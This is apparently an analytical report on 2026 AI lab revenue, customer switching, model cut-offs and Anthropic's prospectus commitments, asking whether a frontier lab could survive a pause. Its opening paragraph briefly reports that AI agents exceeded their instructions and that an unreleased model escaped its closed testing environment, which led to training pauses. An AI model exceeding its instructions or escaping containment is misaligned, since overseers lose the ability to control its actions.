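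A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had also reported an August pause, after an unreleased model escaped its closed testing environment.

OpenAI therefore went 75 days without a new flagship model. When GPT-6.2 Astra arrived, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it almost unusable for really complex tasks. The developer Theo Browne published a letter about hating it, though he praised its skill at operating a computer. A few early testers may not represent paying customers, but the model also scored the same as GPT-6 Astra, and below Claude Fable 5.2, on Artificial Analysis's test of coding agents.

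OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The estimate that this was 20% below plan came from only one of them (박, 2026, *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*). It does fit an earlier report, cited by 虎嗅网, that OpenAI expected a run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion by the end of November, and $50 billion is about 20% less than that.

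### The two Astras at the same age

In the week to December 3, GPT-6.2 Astra accounted for 5.9% of spending on OpenRouter, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 Astra at the same point after its own launch. Both figures are estimates by 06.ai, a site that tracks AI usage, quoted by 虎嗅网. They cover only OpenRouter, whose customers probably switch more readily than most.

The September figure is also in doubt. On September 19, when GPT-6 Astra reached the same age, *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, put the model's share of business spending at about 13%, citing OpenRouter's own statistics. That figure may cover more than one week, while 06.ai may have estimated spending from token counts and list prices. If 13% is the better figure, GPT-6.2 Astra did a little less than half as well as its predecessor, rather than a quarter as well.

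Lower prices account for little of the difference. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (OpenRouter, *GPT-6 Astra*), while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40 (ModelIndex.ai, *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed*, 2026). At the old prices, the same use would have given GPT-6.2 Astra about 7% of spending. It also finishes demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which further reduces what customers pay per task.

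Stronger competition probably mattered more. In early September, GPT-6 Astra's main rival was a model that cost far more per task. By December, customers could also choose Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and two new Gemini models, one of which launched at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. GPT-6.2 Astra might have won a much larger share if OpenAI had released it in September.

Neither figure measures OpenAI's total share. A customer who stayed on GPT-6 Astra, or chose the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, was still paying OpenAI but didn't count towards the 5.9%.

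### Other explanations for the stall

The Journal's sources blamed the stall largely on GPT-6.2, but that model was on sale for only the last two weeks of the two months, so it can't explain why revenue didn't grow in October. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon are more likely causes, since OpenAI had no new flagship to compete with them at that point.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved, might have filled that gap, but Forlini, 박, 杨 and Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, all describe the stall without attributing it to the model's absence. OpenAI came closest to making that connection on November 30, when it wrote that September's pause in training and evaluating its strongest models had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That remark concerned the pause, not the withholding of a model it had already trained. It is unclear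 whether customers would have liked GPT-6.1 Astra any more than they liked GPT-6.2.

Customers may have been cutting AI spending in general. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that weekly spending on its marketplace had not kept pace with token use since early October, and suggests that businesses were managing costs more urgently. A general slowdown can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in October.

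Ramp's payment records complicate this comparison, because token spending by businesses on Ramp grew slowly at both labs that month. The slow growth fits the idea that buyers had become more careful. It also means that most of Anthropic's growth may have come from customers outside Ramp's records.

OpenAI's price cut probably had little effect on its total revenue by the end of November. If customers had moved work worth a tenth of its revenue to the new model, paying 20% less for the same number of tokens would have lowered total revenue by 2%. OpenAI had also decided to stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, now called Grok Build, but reversed that decision on December 2. Any sales it lost because of the decision had nothing to do with the quality of its models.

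The mix of customers makes the flat total harder to interpret. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, almost half of OpenAI's run rate, though some plans cost less and others much more. Most of that income would continue for a couple of months even if developers disliked a new model. 박 reports that neither individuals nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected, but gives no separate figures for the two groups.

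A fall in one part of the business could also have offset growth in another. OpenAI's advertising run rate rose from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month, although the higher figure is extrapolated from one day, Cyber Monday, when online shopping is unusually heavy. Landymore describes OpenAI's overall run rate as subscription income plus a projection from recent usage, so it may not include advertising. If it does include advertising, revenue from everything else may have fallen by as much as 2%.

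### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because they come from its filing for a stock market listing, although the third-quarter accounts were unaudited. The table combines figures from Sacra and from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the nine-month total.

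| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

The fall in Anthropic's quarterly growth from 144% to 47% in the third quarter of 2026 looks less alarming given that it had grown at about the latter rate at the end of 2025, when it was an eighth of the size. It could not have kept growing at 144% for long, since three more such quarters would have brought revenue to almost $170 billion a quarter. But growth also slowed in dollar terms, with Anthropic adding $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

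Quarterly totals also don't show when growth slowed. Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion in July was already 41% above its annualized second-quarter revenue, so most of the third quarter's 47% growth came from customers and usage it had gained by July. The run rate then rose only 9%, to $71 billion, by the end of September.

Mowshowitz attributed the weak quarter to Anthropic's models comparing poorly with rivals' in practice for a time. He said users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, some worried about how long Anthropic kept data from Fable, and GPT-6 Astra was impressive. 机器之心 reported that the share of Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, was stuck at around 11% two months after its release because many businesses found the cheaper Opus 5 good enough. In mid-August, Opus 5 ranked ninth on OpenRouter by tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third.

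From January to June, Anthropic handled more than half of its and OpenAI's combined tokens on OpenRouter. In the first week of September, its share was about 35%. PlayGround.ru's *GPT-6 Astra помогла OpenAI впервые за 2,5 года обойти Anthropic* reports that OpenAI also overtook Anthropic in spending, for the first time in about two and a half years, and credits Astra. But Astra came out on September 3, so that week's figure includes only a few days of its use, and some of the shift may have happened over the summer.

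### Prices, holidays and scarce computers

Price cuts explain only a little of Anthropic's slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the company's estimate that contractual discounts and lower prices on new models took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise growth from 47% to 52%. This may overstate the effect, because some third-quarter usage might not have happened at the old prices.

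Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter, which includes the summer holidays. No such dip was visible in the third quarter of 2025, when Anthropic earned $1.4 billion, more than in the whole first half of that year. But growth that fast could easily hide a small seasonal effect, and the effect might matter more now that large companies provide so much of the revenue.

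A shortage of computing capacity more plausibly contributed to the slowdown. Anthropic used $5 billion of capacity under short-term commitments during the quarter, at significantly higher prices than it pays under long contracts. It would have had little reason to do so if it had spare capacity. If it lacked the computers to serve everyone who wanted Claude, some of the slowdown came from limited supply rather than weaker demand. But Anthropic may also have used the capacity for training, and its accounts do not show how many sales it lost to the shortage.

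Comparison with OpenAI further weakens the case that Anthropic's models held back its revenue. In the quarter when Anthropic supposedly struggled and OpenAI did well, Anthropic's revenue grew 47% and OpenAI's grew nearly 50%. Anthropic added more revenue, $5.4 billion against OpenAI's roughly $3.3 billion. A difference in model quality may still have slowed Anthropic after July, as its run rate suggests, but it had little visible effect on the quarterly totals.

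### Recovery after Opus 5.5

In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering an earlier release of a new model. 机器之心 pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly called for slower AI development only a week before. Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra. It matched Fable 5.1 on most tasks at 40% of the price, or $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

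Customers responded quickly to Opus 5.5, which took 33.4% of spending on OpenRouter in its fourth week, well above GPT-6 Astra's highest share. Some of that spending must have come from users of other Claude models, so that share doesn't measure what Anthropic won from rivals.

The company's run rate is a better guide, and it also shows a recovery. It reached about $81 billion on October 31, according to the company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). It grew by $6 billion between July and the end of September, then by $10 billion in October. Anthropic warned in the same filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (2026).

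The timing fits the view that a better model brought the growth back. The growth is more striking because customers who moved from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5 paid 60% less per token, so Anthropic needed much more usage to increase its revenue. Opus 5.5 may have attracted that usage as much through its low price as through its quality. The end of the holidays and any new computing capacity would also have helped, and one month of data isn't enough to separate these causes.

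The speed of the rebound also suggests that many customers had never fully left and could send more work to Claude through their existing accounts.

### Why a weak quarter is a poor test of a lasting gap

In both episodes, the lab's revenue grew more slowly at least partly because its position had weakened, but it did not fall. By the end of November, OpenAI's annual run rate was about $12.5 billion below plan, or roughly $1 billion a month. If its run rate stayed at $50 billion through December, its fourth-quarter revenue would be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. Someone looking only at quarterly revenue might not notice that growth had stopped.

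Total revenue can also stay flat while customers move their spending to rivals. Suppose OpenAI's existing customers moved 10% of their spending to rivals over the two months, while new customers and new projects added the same amount. If the new business then stopped and the departures continued at the same rate, revenue would halve in 13 months. OpenAI has not published the figures that would show whether its flat revenue included such losses.

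The run rate is too imprecise to rule out a slow decline either. A fall from $51 billion to $49 billion would look like "about $50 billion" at both dates. If the decline continued at that pace, OpenAI's revenue would halve in just under three years.

The two episodes are not independent, because Opus 5.5 helped Anthropic and hurt OpenAI in the same weeks. In both, the weaker lab was still close to its rivals. GPT-6 Astra was less than three months old at the end of November, and Anthropic's customers had waited less than three weeks after Astra's launch for a strong competing model from Anthropic. Customers had good reason to wait for the next model, but they would lose that reason if a lab announced that it had stopped making better ones.

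Customers also need time to leave, and large companies may need longer than OpenAI's two-month stall. In the earlier example of customers with high switching costs, the lab's losses were small at first and grew with each rival release. OpenAI's November revenue reflects only the early part of such a sequence, and OpenAI was still releasing models.

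## Customers cut off from a model and companies that left the frontier

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's customers could keep using its current models while they waited for a better one, but customers who lose access to a model have to move their work elsewhere at once. Cut-offs therefore show how quickly customers can switch. Two cut-offs happened or nearly happened in 2026. A government order took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June, and in August OpenAI told the owner of a popular coding tool that it would stop supplying models for the tool. Good examples of companies falling behind for years are harder to find, because the companies that have done so were all far smaller than today's leading labs.

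### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and took it offline three days later. The US government had ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it therefore had to disable both models for every customer. Customers had almost no warning, since the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and ABC News reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic restored the models in the first days of July.

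Customers who had tried Fable 5 didn't have to leave Anthropic, because Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Most could return to the model they had used the week before. Few can have built much around Fable 5 in three days, so the research firm Forrester expected little direct loss.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned study of daily OpenRouter data, tracked where the usage went. The table gives the study's weekly totals and shares, along with each lab's token count, calculated from them. All figures cover prompt tokens only.

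| Week in June 2026 | All labs, trillion tokens | Anthropic's share | Anthropic, trillion tokens | OpenAI's share | OpenAI, trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before Fable 5 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 3.4% | 0.8 |
| 9–15, launch and withdrawal | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 2.9% | 0.8 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.3% | 1.4 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 4.5% | 1.4 |

In the last week of June, with Fable 5 still offline, Anthropic handled about 23% more tokens than in the week before the model's launch. The whole marketplace grew by a third over the same period, so Anthropic lost share. The study concludes that Anthropic was shrinking in a growing market, but that is true only in comparison with the launch week, when many people were trying a new model.

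How much usage Anthropic lost because of the withdrawal depends on the share it would otherwise have held. At its share from before the launch, it would have handled about 6.1 trillion tokens in the last week of June. It actually handled 8% less. Measured against its launch-week share, the shortfall was 15%. The loss could be larger still, since customers had Fable 5 for only about half of the launch week and its use might have kept growing. It could also be smaller, because a strong new competitor arrived four days after the order and might have taken some of that usage anyway.

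### Did the ban send customers to GLM?

The competitor was GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* names it as the main winner from the ban, with a share that rose from zero to 6.7% in two weeks. Those figures appear to leave out its predecessor, GLM-5.1, which was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total, according to the study's daily figures. If both versions are counted, Z.ai's share rose from roughly 2% to 7%.

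The daily figures also cast doubt on the ban as the cause. If Fable 5's users had been looking for a substitute, some of them should have switched to GLM-5.1 immediately. But its use fell to about 42 billion tokens on the Saturday after the order and 36 billion on the Sunday. On Monday, June 15, it was 50 billion, still below its usual level. The surge began on Tuesday, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Because GLM-5.2 was good and cheap, it would probably have been used a lot that week even if Fable 5 had still been on sale.

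Usage over the next few days is better evidence of how fast work can move. GLM-5.1 jumped to 231 billion tokens on the day of the announcement and 345 billion the day after. By Friday it was back to 67 billion, and its successor, GLM-5.2, was handling 265 billion. Within three days, a large amount of work had moved to one model and then to the next. Software that picks a model for the user may have made some of these switches, and the data can't separate those from switches developers made by hand.

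OpenAI's gain has attracted less attention than Z.ai's, but it may have involved more money. OpenAI's share rose by 1.6 percentage points between the launch week and the end of June, about half as much as Anthropic's fell. That fits Lisk's finding that customers mostly substitute one closed model for another. OpenAI gained about 0.6 trillion tokens a week and Z.ai about 1.9 trillion, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reportedly cost a sixth as much as GPT-5.5. If most of OpenAI's extra tokens went to GPT-5.5 at that price ratio, they brought in nearly twice as much revenue as Z.ai's. These are net changes in labs' totals, so they don't prove that any particular customer left Claude for GPT.

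### After the models came back

Fable 5 returned on worse terms. Coding and debugging requests could fall back automatically to Opus 4.8, and subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on the model. Anthropic also planned to charge separately for it after July 7, but later extended subscribers' full access through July 12. Hacker News users complained of a bait and switch. *Quantitative Analysis* treats these complaints as a lasting loss of trust, but forum posts are weak evidence of what companies pay for.

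The study's usage data end on June 30, before Fable 5 came back, so they can't show how much work returned to it. Two later figures suggest that the damage was limited. The 机器之心 report on Anthropic's slower third quarter put the model's share at about 11% two months after its release, so a good number of customers were using it by then, though they may not have been the same ones who tried it in June. Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion in July, well above its second-quarter level, so any revenue it lost to the ban was small next to its growth.

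For a lab considering a pause, the episode is reassuring only about very short gaps. Anthropic fell back by one model for less than three weeks, and the model it fell back to was still strong. Customers didn't know how long the order would last, but they had no reason to think Anthropic had stopped making better models.

The withdrawal may have done more to change how customers prepare. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommended that companies check export-control risk before buying a model. OpenRouter began selling a service that combines several models as a substitute for Fable 5. A company that set up a second supplier in June for fear of another government order could later use that supplier to leave a lab whose models had fallen behind.

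### OpenAI and Cursor

Labs sometimes cut off customers, usually when the customer has joined a competitor. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of its direct supply of Claude from Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf offered its users a discount on Gemini and let them connect their own Anthropic accounts. The OpenAI deal fell through, and Windsurf's users got Claude back after another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf that July.

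Cursor, a larger coding tool, had much longer to prepare. SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on November 12, the latest date the contract allowed. Until then, Cursor could keep using the models it had but would get no new ones, including GPT-6 Astra.

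OpenAI's stated reason was that Twitter had broken an agreement with it after Elon Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The second complaint is partly about competition, because the violation was using OpenAI's models to help train xAI's own. A lab that supplies models for a rival's coding tool risks helping the rival build a replacement for them.

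Cursor already had replacements. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to, because Cursor had released Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI division in July and offered it on every plan. Cursor also had its own model, Composer 2.5, which it built on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5, according to Sacra. A company that starts from an open model can avoid most of the cost of training and concentrate on the one job its customers pay for. It can then send routine work to its own model and pay for a frontier lab's model only for the hardest tasks.

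The day after OpenAI's announcement, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of user traffic, according to 新智元's *OpenAI与马斯克官宣复合！从放话断供到上架最强GPT，只用了96天* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Truell was negotiating with OpenAI at the time and had an incentive to make the loss sound small. OpenAI's share of Cursor's model costs could also have been well above 5% if its models handled the longer and harder tasks. Even so, 5% of traffic is low for a supplier that had worked with Cursor for nearly four years.

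The cut-off never took full effect. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) reported that more developers and businesses will also get Astra. The companies agreed on stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's outputs, which addresses the worry about training.

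OpenAI's reason for changing its mind is less clear. The company credited technical progress by both teams. 虎嗅网 describes the decision as one of several attempts to find new sales channels while revenue was flat, along with a listing on Amazon's marketplace and a larger deal with the software company Salesforce. Both explanations could be true. If OpenAI did return for the revenue, the dispute suggests that a lab with stalled growth finds it hard to turn away even a customer that competes with it.

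The dispute also left Cursor's users without built-in access to OpenAI's best model for three months, from Astra's release on September 3 until the new agreement. The companies have published no data on what users did in that time, which would be valuable because Cursor's interface stayed the same while one lab's newest model was missing. Some users may have paid OpenAI anyway, because Cursor let developers connect their own API accounts at standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). A lab that loses its contract with an app can therefore keep part of the revenue from the app's users.

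European law gave Cursor little help. The EU's switching rules protect customers that want to leave a provider, but Constantin noted that they do nothing for customers whose provider stops serving them. Those customers have to protect themselves, most obviously by keeping a second supplier ready, which matters more the less notice they get. Anthropic's customers had a few hours in June 2026, Windsurf had a few days, and Cursor had eleven weeks. Eleven weeks is enough to adapt and test most of the applications that earlier engineering studies describe, but a customer with only a few hours needs a fallback it has already tested.

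### When the supplier becomes a competitor

Spellbook, the contract-review company, chose to move much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anthropic had started selling a legal product, so Spellbook was paying a competitor for its models.

At first, competition from Claude's legal tools seemed to help Spellbook. Its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, said in an interview in early 2026 that the company's weekly sales demonstrations had risen from about 200 to 450 in two months, and he largely credited the publicity around those tools (Asplund, in *Scott Stevenson, CEO of Spellbook, on building Cursor for contracts*). He said lawyers who tried Claude then looked for something more specialised. Spellbook had about 4,000 customers, and Stevenson didn't sound worried.

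Spellbook had also built much of its product on Claude. In a customer case study published by Anthropic, Spellbook engineer Jordan Weir said Anthropic's models had several times been "substantially ahead" of the rest. But the case study also describes tests that would make it easy for Spellbook to leave, because they let it judge a new model from any lab without starting from scratch. Spellbook uses Fable to draft criteria for a good answer, has legal experts check them, and then looks for other models that come close. In one test, it runs the same contract review ten times to see whether a model flags the same problems each time.

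Sacra's summary of the Forbes report doesn't include how much money Spellbook moved or how long the move took, and it doesn't rule out other motives. GPT-6 Astra's low cost per task might have drawn some of Spellbook's work that autumn anyway. Even so, Spellbook's long history with Claude didn't prevent the move, and the case shows that a customer can value a lab's models highly, build many features on them, and still move much of its spending within months.

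Very large customers can have similar motives. In October 2026, Microsoft and Meta both wanted their employees to stop using Claude and rely less on outside AI, according to *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026). Both companies build their own AI models. Such customers may leave a lab even while it is ahead, and would presumably leave sooner if it fell behind and their own models were good enough. The risk is concentrated because five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue.

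A lab that stopped improving its models could try to replace lost API revenue by selling finished products for law, finance or software development. Every such product would compete with companies that buy its models, so the lab might lose more customers than it would from falling behind alone.

### Life behind the frontier

Some companies' models have trailed the frontier for years. Their histories are some evidence of what a lab could sell once its models were no longer among the best, but weaker evidence of how fast it would lose its existing customers.

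Cohere, a Canadian company founded in 2019, sells models to businesses and has mostly stayed out of the race for the most capable one. About 85% of its revenue comes from private deployments, according to Sacra's *Enterprise LLMs Chosen by Infrastructure Fit*. In a private deployment, the model runs on the customer's own computers or in a separate part of a cloud, so confidential text never reaches the lab. Cohere's customers include Oracle, the Royal Bank of Canada, Fujitsu and LG. For a bank that can't send its records outside, a weaker model it can run itself may be worth more than a better one it can't use. This kind of horizontal differentiation lets a seller without the best product keep its price up.

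Cohere's business has grown but is still small. Press reports put its annualised revenue at about $100 million in May 2025 and $240 million at the end of that year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's was about $9 billion by then, so Cohere's was less than 3% of that. The same fraction of Anthropic's revenue in October 2026 would be a little over $2 billion a year. That could support a substantial software company, but it would pay for very little of the computing capacity a frontier lab uses.

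Private deployment would also be an awkward fallback for a lab that had paused for safety reasons. To run a model on its own computers, a customer normally needs a copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A lab worried about misuse or theft would probably not want copies of a near-frontier model in hundreds of companies' data centres. It could instead run the model for customers in a protected part of a cloud, but the big cloud companies already sell rival models with similar protections. Private deployment also takes engineers for each customer, so its costs rise faster with sales than an API's do.

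Llama, Meta's family of open models, is the closest thing to a widely used model whose maker stopped improving it. In the Menlo surveys, its share of US companies' spending on open models fell sharply, to 7%, within a year and a half of its last major release.

Llama's usage may have fallen much less than its share. Suppose Llama had half of businesses' open-model use in 2025, and spending on open models then grew 5.4-fold, as Menlo estimates all business AI spending did. With a 7% share, Llama's usage would have fallen by only about a quarter. If the market for open models merely doubled, usage would have fallen by more than 70%. Menlo's figures don't show which is closer. Meta also gave the model away, so it had no API revenue at stake and little reason to defend Llama's position with discounts or sales staff. A closed lab would fight harder for its customers, but they would also be paying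 higher prices for an ageing model.

Inflection left the frontier because Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff in March 2024. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023, and less than two weeks before the hires it had released a model that it described as close to GPT-4. Microsoft also reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for the right to use its models. Inflection then turned to selling customised models to businesses. It had little revenue to lose because its main product had been a free chatbot, and its new model had not been out long enough for customers to abandon it.

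Inflection's case bears on the last step of the argument against pausing, which is that a lab needs revenue to keep its staff. Inflection lost most of its staff while its newest model was still competitive, well before falling sales could have forced layoffs. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models may leave a lab that announces a pause, even if it can still pay them. Others may stay or join because they agree with the pause.

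Cohere is also better known today than companies that failed, which makes falling behind the frontier look safer than it is. Adept, a well-funded company that trained models to operate software, lost its chief executive and much of its team to Amazon in 2024. A fair estimate of the odds of survival would have to include companies like Adept and those that closed before they had any revenue to report.

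None of these companies began with tens of billions of dollars in sales. Cohere built its customer base around private deployment from early on. Most of a frontier lab's customers came for the best available model, so a lab that left the frontier would have to give them new reasons to stay. But it would start with advantages Cohere never had, including a model only months behind the best, a famous name and millions of paying customers. Its revenue could fall by 90% and still be many times Cohere's. Whether it survived would depend on how much of its spending it had already promised to suppliers.

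## What company accounts show about revenue and fixed costs

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay its suppliers about $895 billion, nearly all of it for computing, while customers had promised to pay Anthropic about $14 billion. The company disclosed both figures while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Auditors have checked the accounts for 2025 but not those for 2026.

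### Revenue that customers can withdraw

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave without breaking a contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that contracts let customers reduce their use or end the agreement with little or no notice, which Anthropic lists as a risk in its S-1 filing. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, quotes the company's warning that much of its revenue "is not subject to long-term contractual commitments". In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue included $26.3 billion from metered use and $6.9 billion from subscriptions.

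Anthropic had $13.8 billion in remaining performance obligations on September 30, according to Sacra. This is revenue that customers have contracted for and Anthropic has not yet recognised. Anthropic would earn that much in about two months at the annual run rate of about $80 billion that Sacra estimates for the end of October. Some of the $13.8 billion is probably due after the next twelve months, so the amount guaranteed within that period is smaller. But the total may exclude contracts that last a year or less, which US accounting rules let companies leave out, and customers who have agreed to a minimum often spend more.

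Anthropic has been trying to get firmer commitments from customers. Kahn reports that it offers businesses cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend and no right to cancel. Contracted revenue rose 28% between the end of June and the end of September, but quarterly revenue rose 47%, so contracted revenue fell relative to sales.

Contracts like these would protect a lab that stopped improving its models, but only up to the minimum and only until they expired. The lab would also find it harder to sign new ones after announcing a pause, because few buyers would commit for three years to a model they expected to become outdated.

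The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell rival models, accounted for 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue and 58% of the money it was owed, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Some customers who buy this way have promised to spend a certain amount with their cloud company, but they can often spend it on another lab's model instead.

Anthropic may also lose revenue by enforcing its own rules, however good its models are. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its usage policy or commercial terms.

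### A few very large accounts

Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. Together they spent about $8.3 billion, an average of $1.7 billion each. Anthropic's dependence on them seems to be falling, since Sacra puts their share at 21% in the third quarter, which implies about 29% in the first half. At the third-quarter share, losing an average customer from this group would cost Anthropic about 4% of its revenue.

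More than 11,900 Anthropic customers each spent at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue. About 250 of them spent more than $10 million each, according to Rijo. Even without the five largest, customers in the $100,000-and-over group spent an average of about $1.5 million a year. A customer of that size that cut its bill by 20% would save $25,000 a month, which would pay for 60 days of an engineer's time in less than three months. Most of Anthropic's revenue therefore comes from customers whose bills are large enough to justify testing a rival.

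The other 26% comes from about 40 million smaller customers, who paid an average of roughly $230 each over the year, close to the price of a year's Pro subscription. They have little to gain from comparing models carefully, and they would probably leave more slowly.

### What 900% retention measures

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of approximately 900%, which means its customers from a year earlier now pay, in total, about nine times what they paid then. For an established software company, 120% would be a good result.

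Net revenue retention is a weak measure of customer loyalty, because higher spending by a few customers can offset the loss of many others. Suppose ten customers paid $100,000 each last year. Nine have since left, and the tenth now pays $9 million. Net revenue retention is $9 million divided by $1 million, or 900%. Gross revenue retention, which counts each customer's spending only up to last year's level, is 10%.

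Anthropic's customers have surely been more loyal than that. But Lorica attributes the high figure to customers expanding from small starting points, and the same customers could cut back just as freely. If a company raised its spending from $100,000 to $900,000 in a year, we can infer that it currently finds Claude useful, but not what it would do if a rival's model were clearly better.

Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) gives a similar figure. Older models therefore earned less than $3.4 billion that quarter. In the first quarter, they had earned nearly all of the company's $4.7 billion. Their revenue fell by more than 25% in six months, while total revenue more than tripled.

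Most of that money presumably moved to newer versions of Claude. Some of it moved without customers choosing to switch, because coding tools and chat apps often make the newest model the default and Anthropic shuts down old ones. Still, the figure suggests that a lab can't count on an old model to keep earning what it earned when it was new. If Anthropic had released nothing after March, the older models would have kept some of the revenue that went to their successors, but the accounts can't show how much.

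### What Anthropic owes

The $895.4 billion covers purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic had signed by early November, including leases that have not yet begun. Anthropic will receive computing capacity in return, so the total is not a debt in the usual sense. The table uses Sacra's figures to divide the total by period and shows the average for each year.

| Period | Committed spending | Average per year |
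|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | About $378 billion | About $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | About $30 billion |

From late 2027, Anthropic would need about $116 billion a year for these contracts alone, over 40% more than its October run rate. It says in the filing that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Even a lab that kept all its customers would have trouble paying such bills if it stopped growing.

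Many of the contracts would be hard to get out of. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, and Lorica notes that cancellation terms differ between deals. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic had not filed the computing contracts it signed with the big cloud companies, so outsiders can't check the details. Anthropic also had not disclosed how much of the capacity it has ordered is already running.

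A few suppliers hold most of the contracts. When Anthropic filed in October, it had pledged at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. It had also agreed to lease $161 billion of equipment from the chip company Broadcom over five years. The total is still rising, and the commitment to Google's cloud alone grew from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

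In the third quarter, expensive short-term capacity made up about half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion in computing and infrastructure costs. Anthropic could stop renting this capacity sooner than it could long-term capacity. Nolan explains that it plans to replace it with cheaper long-term capacity in data centres dedicated to its own use. That would lower its costs while the business grows, but make them harder to cut if customers leave.

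The change may also make Anthropic's operating profit a poorer guide to how much cash the company needs in a given quarter. Anthropic records the expense of cloud services as the capacity becomes available, but it treats the Broadcom leases more like equipment purchases and spreads their cost over time.

### Cash in hand

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in liquidity on September 30, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion it could still borrow. That is about twice what its contracts require it to pay over the following twelve months. The figure predates the November share sale, in which Anthropic received proceeds only from the new shares it sold, not from those sold by existing shareholders.

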